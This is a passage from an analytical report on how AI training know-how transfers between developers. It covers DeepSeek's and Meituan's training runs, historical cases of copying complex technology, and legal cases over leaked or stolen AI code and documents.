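| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

DeepSeek states that the total excludes earlier research and all the experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Those experiments include trials of 8-bit training, which covered about a trillion tokens. The total also excludes wages. Renting the 2,048 chips for a full year at the same rate would cost $36 million, more than six times the price of the final run. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think that a final run may take a fifth or less of the compute in a development programme. If that held for V3, the whole programme's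 compute would have cost at least $28 million.

The size of V3's final run was not unusual. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so an American leader's final run for an open model can be as small as a Chinese follower's. The two figures do not show which company was more efficient, because gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than V3 and OpenAI's budget for reasoning training may have been larger.

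### New problems in V4

V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models that DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and can handle a million tokens of text. Some layers merge the stored numbers for every four tokens, which leaves 250,000 entries for a million tokens, and then use only the 1,024 most relevant. Other layers merge every 128 tokens, which leaves about 7,800 entries, and use them all. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the stored data that the previous model, V3.2, would need for a million tokens.

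DeepSeek trained V3 without a single rollback, but V4's loss repeatedly jumped during training. Returning to an earlier checkpoint stopped the jumps only temporarily. The engineers saw that the jumps always came with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They found two fixes.

- The router chooses experts using the model's weights from several steps earlier, which stops the router and the experts from reacting to each other's latest changes. This slows training by about 20%, so the system switches it on after a jump and off again later.
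- The software limits certain values inside each expert to between −10 and 10.

DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these fixes work, so they are a clear example of skill gained by practice. DeepSeek wrote them down and any developer can now try them, but another team would still have to find out whether they suit its own model. DeepSeek's own experience of training V3 had not been enough to prevent the problem.

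V4 also runs its experts in small waves. Each wave starts calculating as soon as it has its tokens, while the network delivers tokens for the next. DeepSeek tested this on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives when running a model. It advises chip designers that 1 GB/s of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. Faster links bring little further benefit for a model like V4-Pro. The company released the code for NVIDIA's chips.

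### Moving to Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to NVIDIA's. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Ascend chips after the Chinese authorities encouraged it to. DeepSeek reportedly never completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to NVIDIA chips for training.

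*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for Epoch AI shortly before that report, explains why this is hard. Huawei introduced its programming software, CANN, in 2019, twelve years after NVIDIA's CUDA, and developers often complain of crashes and poor documentation. Like the Moscow physicists in Collins's study, Huawei responded by sending people, and its engineers visited large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help convert their code.

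It is unclear how much of V4's training ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham cite a Reuters report that DeepSeek used them for some of it, and note that Huawei's statement did not specify a stage. They estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips, the number Liang reportedly gave investors, could serve DeepSeek's current customers and run much of its post-training. They found no evidence that V4's pretraining ran on Huawei hardware, and think that DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve NVIDIA chips for their most important runs.

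Some of DeepSeek's earlier skill doesn't transfer to Huawei's chips. The Ascend 910C doesn't support the kind of 8-bit format that V3 used, so DeepSeek has had to convert its models to whole-number arithmetic to run them there. The newer 950 series does support the format. DeepSeek also writes more of its chip code in TileLang, a higher-level language that makes it less dependent on CUDA. Zhang's article for the news site Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, summarises leaked, unconfirmed investor minutes. According to the minutes, using TileLang lowers performance by only 1–2%, and DeepSeek expects Huawei's remaining software problems to mostly disappear within a year. The minutes also record DeepSeek's view that the main constraint is how many chips Huawei can make.

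Other Chinese teams have published work on domestic hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training all the weights of the V4 models on a Huawei cluster, about three months after the preview came out. China Telecom's *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) includes methods for training on long texts with DeepSeek's sparse attention, a forerunner of V4's design. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller project, an image generator trained on 224 Chinese chips from Hygon. The developers still needed "substantial software engineering" with the server maker's engineers before training was stable.

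### Meituan's 50,000 domestic chips

On 30 June 2026 the delivery company Meituan announced LongCat-2.0, which Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls the largest model yet trained entirely on Chinese-made chips. It has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, using over 50,000 chips. In the model's description, *LongCat-2.0*, Meituan reports no rollbacks and no unrecoverable jumps in loss during training.

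Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested whether this was feasible.

1. The standard approximation for training compute is 6 × active weights × tokens. Here it gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 10²⁵ operations.
2. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than an H800. This rules out Huawei's newer chips and points to something like the Ascend 910B, which Blablová and Rahman rate at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second.
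3. Huawei had reported using about 30% of the theoretical speed in a run on roughly 6,000 Ascend chips.
4. Failures, restarts and delays might leave 40–75% of the time for useful training.

Their central estimate is 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. Across the range in the last step, the run would take 28 to 52 days. Meituan says only that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-hours", while the estimate implies about 41 million.

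By the same approximation, Meituan got about 70 trillion useful operations per second from each chip when it trained LongCat-2.0, a fifth of the roughly 340 trillion DeepSeek got from each H800 when it pretrained V3. An H800 is only about 2.6 times as fast as Meituan's chips in 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit method accounts for part of the remaining difference, and the assumed losses to software and failures account for the rest. With chips that performed like DeepSeek's, Meituan would have needed about 10,000 instead of 50,000.

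Meituan designed both the model and the cluster around the weaknesses of its chips. It moved part of the work from calculation to memory by storing common token patterns in a block of 135 billion weights. It connected up to 48 machines at a time with fast links, which it says raised pretraining speed by about 30%. It also made repeated calculations give identical results, so that engineers could recognise hardware errors.

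The feasibility check shows that the claim is plausible, but it doesn't show whether the training run was efficient or trouble-free. LongCat-2.0 is also some way from the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, it beat GPT-5.5 on two software-engineering tests but not Claude Opus 4.7. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham report that independent tests place it near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model.

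### Methods that crossed the Pacific

American companies have adopted some Chinese methods, though the evidence comes almost entirely from those that publish their research. Microsoft drew on DeepSeek's work for MAI-Thinking-1, and the Meta researchers behind ScaleRL used a precision fix that MiniMax had already published. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, from the American chipmaker AMD, cites DeepSeek's V2, V3 and V4, but a citation doesn't show that AMD used DeepSeek's methods. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use DeepSeek's MLA or DualPipe in their closed models.

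Some resemblances have other explanations. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips scale 8-bit numbers in small groups, much as DeepSeek did, but NVIDIA announced this before DeepSeek published its V3 report.

The movement of techniques to China is easier to see. DeepSeek credits OpenAI's 2025 work for a change to its attention calculation and for limiting values inside experts, which helped to stabilise V4. V4's main training algorithm, Muon, came from the American researcher Keller Jordan and his collaborators, and DeepSeek used refinements by Moonshot. But this imbalance could simply reflect who publishes, since DeepSeek cites what it borrows and a closed laboratory that borrowed from DeepSeek would have no reason to announce it.

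Chinese companies borrow heavily from one another. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes how Meituan first trained its models with DeepSeek's MLA, then switched them to its own sparse attention for the last third of their training on long texts.

### Weak barrier or slow one?

These cases can support the view that know-how is a weak barrier. DeepSeek matched leading models of its time with few and deliberately slowed chips, and Meituan's LongCat team, which according to The Decoder has existed only since 2023, was running 50,000 domestic chips by 2026. Neither needed engineers from a leading company. DeepSeek also published much of what it learned, including its 8-bit and communication code, so later followers could start from there. In Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang attributes every difference from American companies, including talent, to computing power. But in the extracts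 in The Low Down, he blames a shortage of good annotation and says that chips did not limit DeepSeek's pace, so his remarks are poor evidence for either side.

The cases also support the opposite view, because the skill took years to build. DeepSeek's team had been designing and running its own clusters since about 2020, and it learned on A100s that it could buy freely. A company that started under today's export rules would have a harder time. The strongest evidence is DeepSeek's failure with Huawei's Ascend chips, if the Financial Times reported it correctly. One of China's most skilled engineering teams had the chips and Huawei's help, but still could not complete a training run on unfamiliar hardware.

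Much of DeepSeek's know-how also applied only to particular machines or designs.

| DeepSeek's method | Limit it answered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Adding gradients on the server's processor | One network card for eight chips, and a weak processor feature | V3's servers had eight network cards |
| Extra steps to scale 8-bit numbers in groups | No direct support on the H800 | NVIDIA's Blackwell chips do it in hardware |
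| Sending each token to at most four servers | Slow links between servers | DeepSeek dropped the limit for V4 |
| Feeding DualPipe from both ends | Idle time in the schedule | Outsiders found that one end was enough |

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the last change and explains that feeding from both ends forced each chip to hold two copies of its weights. A follower that copied DeepSeek's system exactly would have copied this waste too. The engineers' lasting advantage was probably their ability to find and work around such problems, which they could take to the next cluster.

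As a rough illustration, inexperience in the running example added 15 units to follower A's costs and cut its replication discount from 48% to 33%. If the skill gained from those 15 units lasted for three models, each model would bear 5 units, and the discount would average 43%. If the follower had to switch from NVIDIA to Huawei chips after the first model, it would have to spend part of those 15 units again.

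## What past attempts to copy complex technology show

DeepSeek took years to learn how to run large clusters, although it could read much of what others had published. Economists and historians have studied this difficulty in copying technology in other industries, where enough time has passed to see which copies worked and what they cost.

### What copying cost in other industries

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected figures on 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products, and the original makers estimated what it would take to copy the other 14. The costs covered research through commercial launch, including factories and marketing. Mansfield later reported in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, copying cost about 65% as much as the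 original innovation and took about 70% as long. The cost saving is a replication discount of 35%, between follower A's 48% and follower B's 18% in the running example.

Copying costs varied widely around the average. For about half the products, the copy cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of the original. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original. Mansfield attributes many of these cases to the innovator's technical edge, often know-how from long experience with related products. Patents mattered less. They raised the cost of copying by a median of 11%, and rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the company would have had to publish what it was keeping secret. In a survey by Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), managers in semiconductors and computers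 also rated a head start and production experience far above patents as protection.

Mansfield's times can't be compared directly with the lags that people quote for AI, because he counted from the start of the copier's own research, while AI lags are measured from the leader's release. A follower that had worked on the same problem for two years before the release could show a lag of four months.

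Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured the cost of copying a technology when its owner wants the copy to succeed. He added up the resources companies used to move a manufacturing process to a plant in another country, including engineers' time, training and losses until the new plant ran properly. Across 26 projects, these costs averaged 19% of total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. They were higher when a company was moving a process for the first time. Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) found, across 20 international projects, that finishing sooner cost more.

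The receiving plant thus had a lot to learn even with drawings, training and the owner's cooperation, and a rival without that help would probably have to learn more. The closest AI equivalent is Microsoft's right to use some of OpenAI's confidential methods, but neither company has published what it cost to put them to use.

### The TEA laser

The TEA laser is a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory first ran in 1968, kept classified for two years and announced in early 1970. It was small and cheap, with equipment costing £500 to £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

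For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and at the North American laboratories that had taught them. He found nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned by visiting or telephoning one that had a working laser, or by exchanging staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

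Secrecy accounts for some of this. One scientist said he told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth". But often the owners did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that people who worked from the circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so they built one too.

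Source laboratories sometimes passed on unnecessary requirements. One supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very accurately. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make them, and Collins estimates that this wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

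Over time, more of the skill was written down. A later article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool, and two companies sold finished lasers. One American laboratory that planned to follow the article still telephoned its authors first to check the tolerances. Collins concedes that he chose a field that suited his argument, because it was new and experimental and few people had learned the craft.

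### Two Soviet copies

The Soviet Union made its best-known copy of foreign technology from a complete sample. In 1944 three American B-29s, the most advanced bombers of the war, made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. The United States had refused to supply any, and in June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy. Andrei Tupolev's design bureau took one aircraft apart, kept one as a reference and flew the third. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

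Tupolev's engineers could not copy everything exactly. American factories rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet ones in millimetres, so the engineers had to choose new thicknesses for many panels and check their strength. They used a Soviet engine, whose designer had spent the 1930s building American Wright engines under licence. The finished aircraft was only slightly heavier than the original.

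The Tu-4 flew 23 months after Stalin ordered it, only two months less than the 25 that Boeing's prototype had taken after the US Army's order in August 1940. But Boeing had started with long experience of heavy bombers. Tupolev's bureau would probably have needed far longer to design an equal aircraft itself, so copying mainly spared it the years needed to gain the experience behind Boeing's design.

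The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360 went more slowly. IBM announced this family of computers in 1964 and published its instruction set, the list of operations the machines could perform. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build computers that ran the same instructions, so that they could use IBM's operating systems and many other Western programs. The first machines went into production in about 1972. By then IBM had replaced the range with System/370, and the Soviet version of System/370 didn't appear until the late 1970s.

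Soviet copies of IBM's System/360 ran its software, but Soviet factories could not match IBM's chips or disk drives, and the machines were slower and less reliable. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of System/360, left IBM in 1970 to start his own company, which in 1975 delivered an IBM-compatible machine faster than IBM's own. He used the same instruction set as the Soviet engineers, but he also had experience building such machines and access to American suppliers who could make the parts.

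### Nuclear skills and their loss

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the skill of designing nuclear weapons could die out if a generation stopped practising it. Later builders would then have to reinvent much of it, even if the documents survived. MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers, who stressed how much their work depended on judgement. Computer programs could not settle every question, and designers learned what to trust by designing weapons and seeing them tested.

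Countries that had help copying the American atomic bomb still took years to build one. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but did not test a copy until 1949, taking longer than the original project had. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, began its own project in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. These times are weaker evidence of missing know-how than they seem, because both countries also had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, which takes years however much the designers know.

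Fogbank, a material the United States made for its warheads in the 1980s, is a cleaner example because the country that lost the skill had also invented it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, report that when the United States later needed more, few records of the process survived and almost all the expert staff had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million. Los Alamos later explained that the original ingredients had contained an impurity, which the modern process removed. The impurity turned out to be essential, which the workers of the 1980s had not known.

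### Has complexity made copying harder?

Gilli and Gilli, two researchers on military technology, use Fogbank to help argue that growing complexity has made weapons much harder to copy. Many scholars of international relations assume that a rising power can copy its rivals' weapons cheaply, which Gilli and Gilli accept was true around 1900. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Problems arise where parts interact, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. There are about 45,000 possible pairs among 300 parts and about 45 billion among 300,000.

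They argue that complexity makes copying harder in two ways. To use what it learns, a copier now needs more laboratories, test facilities and skilled workers, and more specialised ones. A car maker could switch to aircraft engines in the First World War, but today's aircraft engine makers use machine tools more precise than any commercial company needs. Knowledge is also spread across larger teams. Fifty engineers designed the F-117 stealth aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so an engineer who changes sides takes only a fraction of what the team knows.

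Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts to copy complex technology, one of which was Germany's effort to match HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship commissioned in 1906 that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had been building advanced warships for little more than a decade, and its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design, but it still matched the ship within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit, against 2.45% of British ones, and German armour was better for its weight.

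China began work on a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had examined a crashed F-117, assembled Russian fighters under licence, bought foreign engines and obtained American designs by hacking. The J-20 still took about as long to enter service as the F-22 had, and when it did so in 2017, its engines were a serious weakness. Gilli and Gilli estimate that China saved only 14–20% on each aircraft, though the prices they give, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16–30%. Both figures are based on the price of one aircraft, so they are weak evidence about the cost of development.

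Jet engines held China back most. Spinning parts may need clearances from their casing accurate to a tenth of a millimetre. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. At one stage, the engines in China's version of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the original. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but an advanced engine meant for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. Engineers had not found the main cause by 2018. At an air show that November, three of the four J-20s flew with Russian engines.

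China has made progress since then. J-20s with Chinese engines flew at the same air show in 2021, more than three decades after China began developing the engine family they used.

Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars the article criticised, had written that specific technologies are not hard to copy, and that military technology could become more "lootable" as it drew more on the commercial sector. His response and one from Shahryar Pasandideh appeared in the same journal in autumn 2019, with the authors' answer (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). The J-20 is a poor test of the idea about commercial technology because stealth coatings have few civilian uses. AI models are a better test because companies build them from commercial chips and widely used software.

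The comparison of the two copies also leaves out an important difference between the copiers. Germany in 1906 lacked experience with battleships but already led in steel and chemicals, and its armour and shells drew on both. China in the late 1990s had mainly built Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the contrast must come from these different starting points, not from the complexity of stealth fighters. USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given to a US congressional commission in January 2014, credited China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and access to foreign technology, including by espionage. This fits with China copying more easily as its industry improved.

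Gilli and Gilli have a better answer to this objection in the F-22 itself. The United States stopped producing it in 2011, and a 2017 study estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, even though the country had every design and the same industry. Part of that sum would replace tools and suppliers, however, so it does not measure lost skill alone.

### Why some copies came quickly

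The cases differ in what the copiers started with and in how good the copy had to be.

| Copy | What helped | What hindered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought, by Germany | Strong steel and chemical industries | Late start, little help from Britain | Equal ships in 3–5 years |
| TEA laser, by British laboratories | Visits to working lasers; crude parts often worked | Missing details in the articles | Several built within about 18 months |
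| B-29, by the Soviet Union | Three complete aircraft; a related engine | Metric materials | First flight in 2 years |
| System/360, by the Soviet Union and its allies | Published instruction set; IBM's software | Weaker chips and disk drives | Slower machines, about 8 years after IBM's announcement |
| Jet engines, by China | Purchased engines, foreign partners | Very fine tolerances; limited experience | More than 30 years |
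| Fogbank, by the United States | The original maker's own industry | Lost staff and records | 10 years |

Having a sample helped most when the copiers could make the parts. Tupolev copied the B-29 from samples, while China struggled for decades to match foreign jet engines it could take apart. Open-weight AI models are better samples than either, because anyone can copy the weights perfectly at almost no cost. A follower that only wants the model's abilities has nothing to manufacture. Training the next model is harder, because the weights don't include a record of how they were trained. Customers of a closed model have less to go on, since they can see its outputs but not its weights.

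AI followers can buy a matching industrial base more easily than they can meet the other conditions for copying, if export rules allow it. Developers in many countries use the same NVIDIA chips and free software, much as sewing-machine and car makers once used the same machine tools. In this respect AI is more like shipbuilding in 1906 than stealth aircraft today. A follower that must use other chips is in a position closer to that of the Soviet computer engineers. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly failed to train on Huawei chips, though Meituan's success on domestic chips suggests that the gap can close in a few years.

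Whether a lab could build a TEA laser depended on contact with people who had done the work, but DeepSeek and Meituan apparently built their models without engineers from the leading American companies. One reason may be that AI developers publish working programs. A training program must specify every step to run, whereas the laser's circuit diagram did not show the length of a wire. Published programs do not convey know-how about data, hardware faults and failed experiments, and the laser is still a good guide for that know-how. Collins's evidence on go-betweens suggests that a recruit from a leading company can pass on know-how only from work that he or she has done. But AI teams are small compared with those that develop modern weapons. Several dozen people wrote the software for DeepSeek's first large cluster, so a few recruits could bring a much larger share of the know-how behind it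 than a few defectors could bring from the F-35 project.

The next condition is whether a worse copy is good enough. A Tu-4 only had to carry a bomb far enough, and the Soviet computers were useful because they ran IBM's programs, even if slowly. A fighter has to beat the other side's fighters. Most uses of AI are more like the computers, because people will still buy a model that answers customers' questions a little less well at a fifth of the price. Where two sides use AI against each other, as in hacking and defending networks, a small difference in ability could matter, as it does between fighters.

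Training an AI model also tolerates more error than physical engineering does. Engineers can resume a crashed training run from its last checkpoint, but a pilot cannot undo an engine failure. In DeepSeek's trials, low-precision 8-bit arithmetic did little harm. Gilli and Gilli, writing for War on the Rocks, describe 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as a relatively small error rate that still causes serious trouble in a fighter jet's software. At that rate, the F-35's 5.6 million lines would contain about 33,000 defects. AI software surely has many defects too, but most of them probably reduce speed or quality somewhat without stopping the run.

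A few training errors are as damaging as a badly fitted engine part. Chat markers, for example, ruined an Olmo model's maths score. But engineers can often reproduce such a fault within days, change one line and try again. China's engineers could not do this with the engine that exploded in 2015, because each test destroyed or wore out expensive hardware.

Fast experiments are the biggest difference between AI and the older cases. They also explain why Fogbank has no close parallel in a well-run AI company. A developer that keeps its data, code and random settings can repeat a small run exactly, including any impurities, even if no one knows which ones mattered. Another company can do the same if it gets the files.

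Large clusters bring back some of the difficulty of copying older technology. Some of their faults, like Meta's power-control delay, are physical and appear only at full size. Full-size runs are also slow, so on the same machines a developer can repeat a ten-hour test more than 800 times in a year but a three-month training run only four times. A follower whose first two large runs fail loses half a year, and its small experiments may not have revealed the problems beforehand.

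## Stolen documents, leaked code and the people who can use them

A follower could avoid some failed training runs if it had the leader's files. Its savings would depend on which files it had and whether its staff could use them.

### What each kind of leak leaves undone

The table ranks what could leak, starting with the material that takes the least skill to use.

| Leaked material | What the recipient can do with it | What the recipient still has to supply |
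|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Run the model | Chips and software to run it on |
| Training code | Read each step of the leader's method and repeat small runs | Data, a similar cluster, and engineers who can fix the code when it breaks |
| Configuration files and logs | Start from settings that worked and avoid those that failed | Its own training code, and a sense of which settings suit only the leader's machines |
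| Design documents | Follow the leader's overall plan | The code and nearly all the engineering |
| A single idea | Try the right kind of method | Everything else, including the experiments that make it work |

Weights come first because running a model is far easier than training one. At one byte per weight, a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro would fit on about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but it would need more memory to process long texts.

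Weights give the recipient the current model, but they don't record the training data, the order of the training stages or the experiments that failed, so the recipient can't repeat the leader's later improvements. Stolen weights would still be more useful than API access for distilling the model into another one, because the thief could see every token's probability and the hidden reasoning, but distillation could pass on only what the stolen model had already learned.

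The order of the middle rows depends on the recipient. DeepSeek already has training code that suits its own machines, so it might learn more from a rival's logs, which record failures that companies rarely publish, than from its code. A start-up would probably want the code. A single idea can be enough for a company that has everything else, as DeepSeek showed after OpenAI announced that o1 relied on reinforcement learning.

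### Google's supercomputer files

The best-documented theft involves design documents. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the software that lets them communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

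A company building its first large cluster lacks much of this knowledge, and Ding tried to sell it. While still working for Google, he founded a company in Beijing and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In one slide, described by The Wire China, he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips.

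At the trial, the two sides disagreed about what the documents were worth outside Google. The defence compared them to one piece of a complex puzzle. It argued that Google's patents already described much of the technology and that the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). It also said none of the 105 documents met the legal definition of a trade secret. Prosecutors replied that Google had taken more than a decade to develop the technology, and that Ding stole because he wanted more than "his own knowledge or skill could provide".

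In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as saying that Ding had merely come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

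On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

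The judge also found that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up going. Ding's lawyers cited this finding when they asked for a light sentence, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The finding fits the view that documents are of little use without an experienced team, but it is weak evidence because Ding had only two or three months to work on the company full-time. He left Google at the end of December 2023, and a grand jury indicted him in March 2024. An established company with its own cluster and hundreds of engineers might have made much better use of the same documents.

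### xAI's missing source code

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges a theft of more directly usable material. Its *Complaint* (2025) accuses Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of copying confidential files from his work laptop three days before he resigned to join OpenAI. Li had access to every part of xAI's technology, and the company says he admitted the copying in a handwritten document. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes the allegation as covering the entire source code. xAI claims that the material could save a rival billions of dollars and years of engineering, though a company suing for theft has a strong incentive to estimate high.

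Li's case can't test that estimate because he never started at OpenAI. A court barred him from working there until xAI confirmed that he no longer held its files, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. xAI then sued OpenAI, noting that eight of its employees had left for OpenAI at about the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again, permanently, in June. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that she considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring.

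California law makes it easy for know-how to move between companies in this way. In many other places, a company can argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar job at a rival. California courts reject that argument, so the company has to show that the rival actually acquired, disclosed or used a secret. An engineer can therefore take practised skill to a competitor, as long as they leave the company's files behind.

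Even a company with a good case would struggle to prove that a rival had used its files. Beck Reed Riden points out that a frontier model's source code runs to millions of lines, and that nobody can trace one stolen file to one ability of the finished model. Because a finished model doesn't reveal how it was made, followers can't infer the leader's method and the leader can't detect a theft.

The closest thing to a measured gain from taking code comes from self-driving cars. WeRide accused former executives of copying its source code and founding a rival, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert witness said nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did but most competitors did not. In 2019 a court found this evidence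 enough for a preliminary injunction. If the expert was right, people who already knew the code saved most of the development time by taking it with them. But that estimate comes from one side's witness, and a preliminary injunction is not a final judgment.

### Claude Code's source

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, available to every rival. An update included a file that could be used to turn the scrambled release version back into readable source. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the leak exposed more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files, and people had copied the code more than 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down. heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* reports that one public copy soon contained what looked like a rewrite in Python.

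Anthropic confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026) and attributed it to human error in packaging the release. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that it was the second exposure of Claude Code's source in just over a year, and that the leaked material included unreleased features and internal data on model performance. A few days before the leak, Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. Rivals could learn little more from that announcement than that a stronger model was possible.

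The Claude Code source is for the program that carries out the model's commands and controls its permissions. It doesn't include Claude's weights or the code that trained them. Competitors could copy the tool's design and see which features Anthropic was planning, but they would have to connect it to their own model. The practice tasks and graders used to teach Claude to program stayed inside Anthropic.

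Researchers could in principle compare rival coding tools before and after the leak, since its date is known. But competitors were improving their models at the same time, so the leak's effect would be hard to isolate. No one has yet publicly measured how much capability a developer gained from leaked or stolen AI material, in this case or any other.

### What recruits carry, and what they cost

A recruit can bring the skill needed to use leaked files. But Epoch AI points out that people move in both directions. Some leave companies with a lot of compute for smaller ones, such as Mistral AI in France, while others leave smaller companies and universities for the leaders. The leaders can often outbid a follower for its best people, so hiring does not clearly favour the follower.

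According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn 50,000–100,000 yuan a month, paid 14 times a year, which Epoch AI converts to $100,000–200,000 a year. It says the American salaries are about twice as high even after allowing for purchasing power. But its conversion uses roughly the market exchange rate of seven yuan to the dollar, and seven yuan buys more in China than a dollar buys in the United States, so the gap in purchasing power is probably smaller.

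High pay is also an imperfect sign that know-how is scarce, because a researcher who can run experiments on ten times as many chips is worth more to an employer even without knowing any secrets. A better measure would be the premium a follower pays for someone who has worked on a very large training run over an equally able researcher who has not. Senior hiring, such as Meta's in 2025, comes closer to that comparison than junior salaries do.

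According to Epoch AI, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, which limits how much know-how returns to China. China's government uses "talent plans" to encourage people to come and contribute to the country's technology. Ding applied to one in Shanghai and promised to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. Prosecutors said he had lied to Chinese investors about his credentials. Investors who have never built a large cluster may not be able to tell whether a recruit has built one.

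### The skill needed to use outside knowledge

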